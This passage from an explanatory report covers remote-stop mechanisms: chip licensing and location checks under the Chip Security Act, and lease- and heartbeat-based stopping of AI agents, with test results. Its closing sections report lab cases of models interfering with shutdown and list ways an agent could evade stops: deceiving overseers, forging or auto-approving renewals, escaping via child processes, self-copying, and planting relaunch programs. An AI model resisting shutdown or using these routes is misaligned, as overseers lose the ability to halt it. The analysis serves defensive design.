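Petrie's 2025 design does not specify who decides, although he mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as candidates. In the 2024 paper, he argued that chipmakers probably should not decide, because they have a conflict of interest. For example, they may want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. They could still run the servers that distribute licences approved by a regulator.

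A chip stops when its licence is not renewed, whether the refusal was justified, the refusal was unjustified, or a cable broke. A government could withhold licences to stop a dangerous training run, or to put pressure on a foreign company in a trade dispute. Using them for pressure would be a deliberate false stop, and the company would have no way around it. Under a two-out-of-three quorum, no single government could force such a stop. Foreign buyers would be sensible to ask for a protection like this before depending on licensed chips.

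### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are closer to requiring location checks, which can help find a smuggled chip but cannot disable it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a common method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips.

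If someone blocks the signal, the location check fails but the chip keeps computing. The failed check gives a regulator a reason to investigate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the policy institute IAPS, treats remote locking as a separate ability that regulators might gain later if chips acquire the necessary controls.

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Huizenga (2026) offered a version in the House of Representatives in June 2026, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported AI chips have a way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Site audits, company attestations and signal-based location checks could all qualify. The department could also require reports when a check fails, after allowing reasonable time for repairs.

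Huizenga's text does not direct the department to require anything that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page that supports the bill, claims that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. This overstates at least the June text, which does not stop a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily.

The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

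The chip industry had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm this. But CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that, at the end of November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its location-tracking tool, which already covered more than 100,000 processors. This undermines the industry's objection to location checks, but it does not show that off-switches would work.

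Foster wants to go further with a bill planned for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to keep unlicensed chips from booting. Neither report describes licence renewals while a chip is running. A chip that checked its licence only at start-up could run for months on one approval if nobody switched it off, so the bill would have to require repeated checks to give regulators the kind of stop that Petrie proposes.

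## AI agents that stop without a heartbeat or renewed permission

A chip licence would stop everything the chip runs. People who run AI agents usually want to be able to stop one agent or task and leave the rest working. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. The tools can include a web browser or a payment service. An agent may run for hours with nobody watching, and it may start other agents, called sub-agents, to do parts of the work.

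An AI agent's equivalent of a heartbeat-controlled relay is a lease, a permission to act that expires unless an overseer renews it. The overseer may be a person or a program acting on a person's behalf.

### A silent agent may still be working

Heartbeats are common in software, but usually to detect failures rather than to stop anything. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a standard way for agents to report their condition to a status server. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval, from one second to five minutes. If nothing arrives for 2.5 intervals, the server marks the agent "unreachable" and notifies observers, such as dashboards and other programs. In one example, the server marks a web-browsing agent with a 10-second interval unreachable 25 seconds after its last message.

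The protocol does not halt the agent. The web-browsing agent may have crashed, or it may have lost only its connection to the status server and still be filling in forms on websites. The server cannot distinguish these cases, so it keeps displaying the agent's last known task and marks it as stale.

An operator can also label an agent "quarantined", but other software has to enforce the quarantine. The protocol lets the operator revoke the credential the agent uses to send reports. The server then rejects the reports and the agent soon shows as unreachable, but the agent can continue all its other work.

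Someone could use these reports to stop an agent, for example by withdrawing an unreachable agent's access to other services. This would work only if the withdrawal reached each service, and false alarms would also stop agents. The 2.5 intervals allow for one lost heartbeat but not two in a row. If 1% of heartbeats failed independently, an agent with a 10-second interval would cause a false alarm about every 28 hours, and a fleet of 100 would cause one about every 17 minutes. That rate is tolerable for alarms on a dashboard but would be a nuisance for stops.

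Heartbeats can also keep arriving after the agent's work has frozen, if a separate part of the program sends them. Gosmar and colleagues therefore recommend sending heartbeats from the main work loop, with a counter that rises only when the agent makes progress. They acknowledge that an agent under an attacker's control can still send convincing heartbeats indefinitely.

### The permission has to reach the agent or its tools

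These heartbeats run from the agent to the overseer, so the overseer learns something about the agent when they stop. For a loss-of-signal stop, the overseer's permission has to reach the agent's side. Either the agent's tools or its runtime (the software that runs it) then has to act when that permission stops arriving.

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home system that checks permission at each device. A root agent takes requests from the household and passes tasks to two manager agents, which control lights, speakers, a television and other devices. A manager needs a lease from the root agent for every change it makes. The lease names the manager, the device, the permitted operation and its limits, and an expiry time. A simple program in front of each device, called an adapter, rejects any command without a current lease that covers it. If the root agent stops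 responding, the managers can continue planning but cannot change anything once their leases expire.

HearthNet's managers also send heartbeats, but for a different purpose. If a manager misses two in a row, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and may give its tasks to another manager.

The adapters are ordinary programs rather than AI agents, so a manager cannot argue with them or extend its own lease. A timer inside the agent's code would be much weaker, because many agents can edit files and run commands on the computer they run on. The enforcing timer should therefore be outside the agent's reach, much as the trash-barrel robots needed a watchdog on the motor controller. It could run on a separate machine or inside the service the agent is calling. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a new Nvidia platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine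 an agent if it tries to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in. The platform responds to an escape attempt rather than a missing heartbeat, but the same separation would protect a timer.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a runtime that pauses AI agents when their permission to run lapses. The agents launch scientific simulations on supercomputers. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that makes the system. A supervisor program wraps each agent and sends a heartbeat every second, signed by a hardware security device. A group of servers answers each valid heartbeat with a new lease, which lets the agent keep running for a limited time. The supervisor checks the lease ten times a second. If the lease has lapsed, the supervisor pauses the agent and every process the agent has started, and it resumes them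 when a lease returns. If the security device reports tampering, the supervisor kills them instead.

The supervisor uses its own clock to time each lease from the moment it sent the heartbeat, and subtracts a safety margin. A slow reply therefore shortens the lease instead of extending it, and the agent always stops before the lease expires by the coordinators' count.

The supervisor runs under the same user account as the agent so that sites can install it without administrator rights. This is one weakness of the design, because Linux normally lets a process kill others under the same account. The agent could therefore kill the supervisor unless another control keeps the agent from running kill commands.

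### What happened when the leases ran out

Metere tested the system by killing some of its four coordinators while work was in progress. At least three of them had to agree before any lease could be renewed.

| Work in progress | Coordinators killed | Lease | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-process simulation | None | 6 s | No pauses |
| 16-process simulation | 1 of 4 | 6 s | No pauses |
| 16-process simulation | 2 of 4 | 6 s | All paused after 3.2 s and resumed 1.3 s after the restart |
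| 16 AI agents | 2 of 4 | 10 s | All paused after 7.8–7.9 s and resumed 2.0–2.1 s after the restart |

In the last test, the four simulations the agents were running paused with them. No agent sent a request to its language model during the pause, although one request sent beforehand still completed.

This is good evidence that the stop works when the coordinators disappear. It is little evidence about false stops, because everything ran on one computer and no message crossed a real network. None of the 16 agents paused in an undisturbed run of 17.5 minutes, but an office network or a data-centre link might fail only once a day or once a month.

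Two accidents during development suggest that bugs in the permission system may cause as many false stops as the network does. In the first, a new coordinator joined the group before it was ready. The group then had three members, all of which had to agree, so it could not renew any leases until the new coordinator started. In the second, 16 agents started at once and their requests collided at the shared security device. All 16 halted, although nobody had tampered with anything. Metere fixed both faults.

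The HearthNet test was smaller. The system rejected all five expired or invalid leases, a sample small enough that the true failure rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. It made no false rejections, but Zhan and colleagues don't report how many valid commands they tried. They also didn't measure what happens to a household when the root agent loses its connection. No published test of agent leases appears to have measured false stops on a working network.

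A false stop may do less harm here than on a farm or in a mine, because nobody has to drive out to restart the agents or is standing beside them when they start. If the agents resume by themselves two seconds after the coordinators return, a one-minute outage every day takes up less than 0.1% of their working time.

A different danger of automatic resumption is that the agent may act on information from before the pause. HearthNet guards against this by tying each lease to a version of the home's shared records. If the records have changed since the root agent approved a command, the command fails and the manager has to ask for approval again.

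### Whose silence stops the agents

In both systems, software grants the leases. HearthNet's overseer is itself an AI agent. Metere's coordinators renew a lease automatically as long as the agent's machine reports no tampering, so a renewal doesn't show that a person still approves.

With four coordinators, one of them on the operator's computer, the other three can keep renewing leases if someone cuts the operator's connection. To stop an agent, the operator has to send them an instruction to remove it, which is a commanded stop that a broken link can block. Metere also allows a group of two coordinators, for example the operator's computer and one machine on the cluster. Both must agree to every renewal, so the agents pause whenever the operator's computer goes offline. This gives the operator a loss-of-signal stop, but a laptop going to sleep would trigger it.

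It makes more sense for the operator's console to renew leases automatically while the operator is logged in than for a person to approve each renewal. The operator can then stop the agents by ending the renewals. With a 60-second lease, a person would have to give each agent at least 480 approvals in an eight-hour day, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face repeated requests start approving them by reflex.

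### Agents that start other agents

Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone shuts down an agent but its sub-agents keep running, with nobody in charge of them. They suggest three controls:

- **Recursive shutdown**, in which an agent that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to do the same.
- **Time limits**, so that orphaned agents shut down by themselves.
- **Caps** on the number of sub-agents and on the resources they use, which limit the damage in the meantime.

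Recursive shutdown is a commanded stop, so if the lead agent crashes before it sends the stop message, or the message gets lost, the sub-agents keep running. A fixed time limit needs no message, but it has to be long enough for the longest task, which might take hours. A lease is in effect a short time limit that the overseer keeps extending.

When agents grant leases to other agents, the delays before they stop can add up. Suppose an overseer supervises a lead agent, which supervises a sub-agent, which supervises a third agent, and every lease lasts 60 seconds. The overseer renews the lead agent's lease and then stops sending signals. Just before that lease ends, the lead agent can renew the sub-agent's lease for another 60 seconds, and the sub-agent can later do the same for the third agent. The third agent may therefore run for nearly 180 seconds after the overseer's last signal. If no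 lease can end later than the one above it, all three agents stop within 60 seconds of that signal.

| Agent | Latest stop if each level renews the next independently | Latest stop if no lease may outlast its parent's |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 60 s | 60 s |
| Sub-agent | 120 s | 60 s |
| Third agent | 180 s | 60 s |

The second rule can cause false stops if the renewals are badly timed. Suppose each agent gets a renewal every 20 seconds, so the lead agent's lease never has less than 40 seconds left. If the sub-agent gets its renewal just before the lead agent does, it receives only 40 seconds and is down to 20 by its next renewal. The third agent can fall to zero in the same way, so the slightest delay would stop it even though every link is working. In general, with leases of length L and renewals every R seconds, the kth agent in the chain, counting the lead agent as the first, can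 fall to L − kR seconds.

The remedy is to pass each renewal down the chain as soon as it arrives. Every agent then has about 40 seconds to spare, no matter how far down the chain it is.

An outage at the top still stops every agent below it. If the overseer has five lead agents, each lead agent has five sub-agents, and each sub-agent has five more, an outage of more than a minute at the top stops all 155 agents. Losing the link to one lead agent stops 31, and losing a link at the bottom stops one. The overseer's connection therefore needs the most protection, such as a backup server that can take over within 40 seconds.

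Metere avoids nesting by having the coordinators issue a lease directly to every agent and to each process of the simulations the agents launch. Every lease then has the same maximum length, but the coordinators have to keep track of every process, and losing the coordinators still stops the whole system.

### How much an agent can do before its lease ends

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the maximum number of actions an agent can take after its overseer withdraws permission as the agent's speed multiplied by the length of its lease. With a 60-second lease, an agent that performs ten actions a second can carry out up to 600.

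A lease can instead allow a fixed number of actions, as Petrie's chip licences do. With a budget of 50, the agent can perform at most 50 more actions, however fast it works. The limit held in all 120 experimental runs described in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. It applies to each permission separately, though, so three agents with 50 actions each could perform 150 in total.

As with the chips, an agent can make its budget last longer by running slowly. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) defines leases by a budget of actions but notes that a system could also attach a deadline. Using both seems sensible, because the deadline would stop a slow agent that still had actions left, while the budget would still limit a fast one.

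### Work that continues after the agent stops

A stopped machine usually does nothing more, but instructions left by an AI agent may still be carried out after it stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has made a reservation with an outside service and put a message in a queue. Even after the operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's password and sees its process exit, another program can pick up the message and complete the reservation.

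The controls that ship with agent software also leave such gaps. According to *Stop Means Stop* (2026), people who pause or cancel an agent assume that none of its restricted actions will take effect in the meantime. Zhu and Wang report that in earlier tests of these controls, some tasks kept running after a cancellation or timeout.

Zhu and Wang tested the problem with simulated services and an action the agent had scheduled. The action went through in all three runs where they only cancelled the task or withdrew its authority at the source. The action failed in both runs where they also added a check at the service that carries it out.

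A lease therefore controls an action only if something checks the lease before the action happens. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) points out that the overseer may withdraw permission after the agent has checked the lease, so the check also has to come at the last moment. For example, a payment service should check the lease when it moves the money, not when the agent first requests the transfer.

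If two teams share an agent and one withdraws its permission, stopping the agent altogether would be a false stop for the other team. Zhu and Wang let the agent continue only the work that the other team's permission covers by itself.

### Halting in the middle of a task

If an agent is changing a customer's flight and its lease expires after it cancels the old booking but before it makes the new one, the customer is left without a flight. Pausing the agent is better than killing it, because a paused agent can finish once its lease is renewed, but the last seat may be gone by then.

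Metere's supervisor lets a program check whether its lease is still valid before taking an irreversible step. If the step has two parts, such as cancelling a booking and making a new one, the program also needs to know how much time is left. If rebooking takes up to eight seconds and the lease has five seconds left, the program should get a renewal before cancelling anything. It is better to build this check into the booking tool than to rely on the agent, which might skip it.

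Stopping an agent can also cause harm by interrupting services it was running. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that a trusted replacement take over any essential service before the agent stops. This works for a planned shutdown, but if the signal is lost suddenly, the replacement must already be running. Shutting down also cannot undo what the agent has done outside its operator's systems, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that consequential actions may be impossible to reverse.

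### What changes for an agent that resists being stopped

In some laboratory tests, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though it is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary use.

An agent that acts to keep running could defeat a commanded stop by closing a network connection or deleting the program that listens for the stop message. If the agent runs on a lease, which expires unless the overseer renews it, cutting the connection would end its permission to run, so it would have a reason to protect the link. This follows from the design, but no published experiment seems to have compared how agents behave under the two kinds of stop.

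The agent could also keep running by getting its lease renewed, either by behaving as the overseer wants or by hiding that it doesn't. Leases don't protect against successful deception, because the overseer keeps renewing them. Alternatively, the agent might set up a script that approves renewals automatically. Staff tired of false stops might do the same, which would be the software equivalent of bridging a relay.

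The second way is to forge renewals. Signatures make this hard as long as the agent cannot access the signing key. Metere keeps the keys in separate hardware devices, so an attacker who takes over a computer cannot copy them.

The third way is to escape the need for renewals, which an agent can do even by accident. In an early version of Metere's system, the pause stopped the agents but not the simulations they had started, because those ran in a separate session. The supervisor now looks for every process descended from the agent before it pauses anything.

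A copy of the agent on somebody else's computer would be much harder to stop. Blycha and colleagues cite a warning in research published by Anthropic in October 2026 that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A copy running where nobody checks leases would keep running after they expire. It still couldn't use any tool that requires a valid lease, so checks in the tools limit what a copy can do even without checks in the runtime. Licensed chips could stop the copy itself, but only if it were running on them.

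Before its lease runs out, an agent could also leave a small program on another machine that starts a new copy of the agent when the original's heartbeat stops. The overseer can reduce this risk by limiting where the agent can start programs, and by making the agent's access to accounts on other machines expire when its own lease does.
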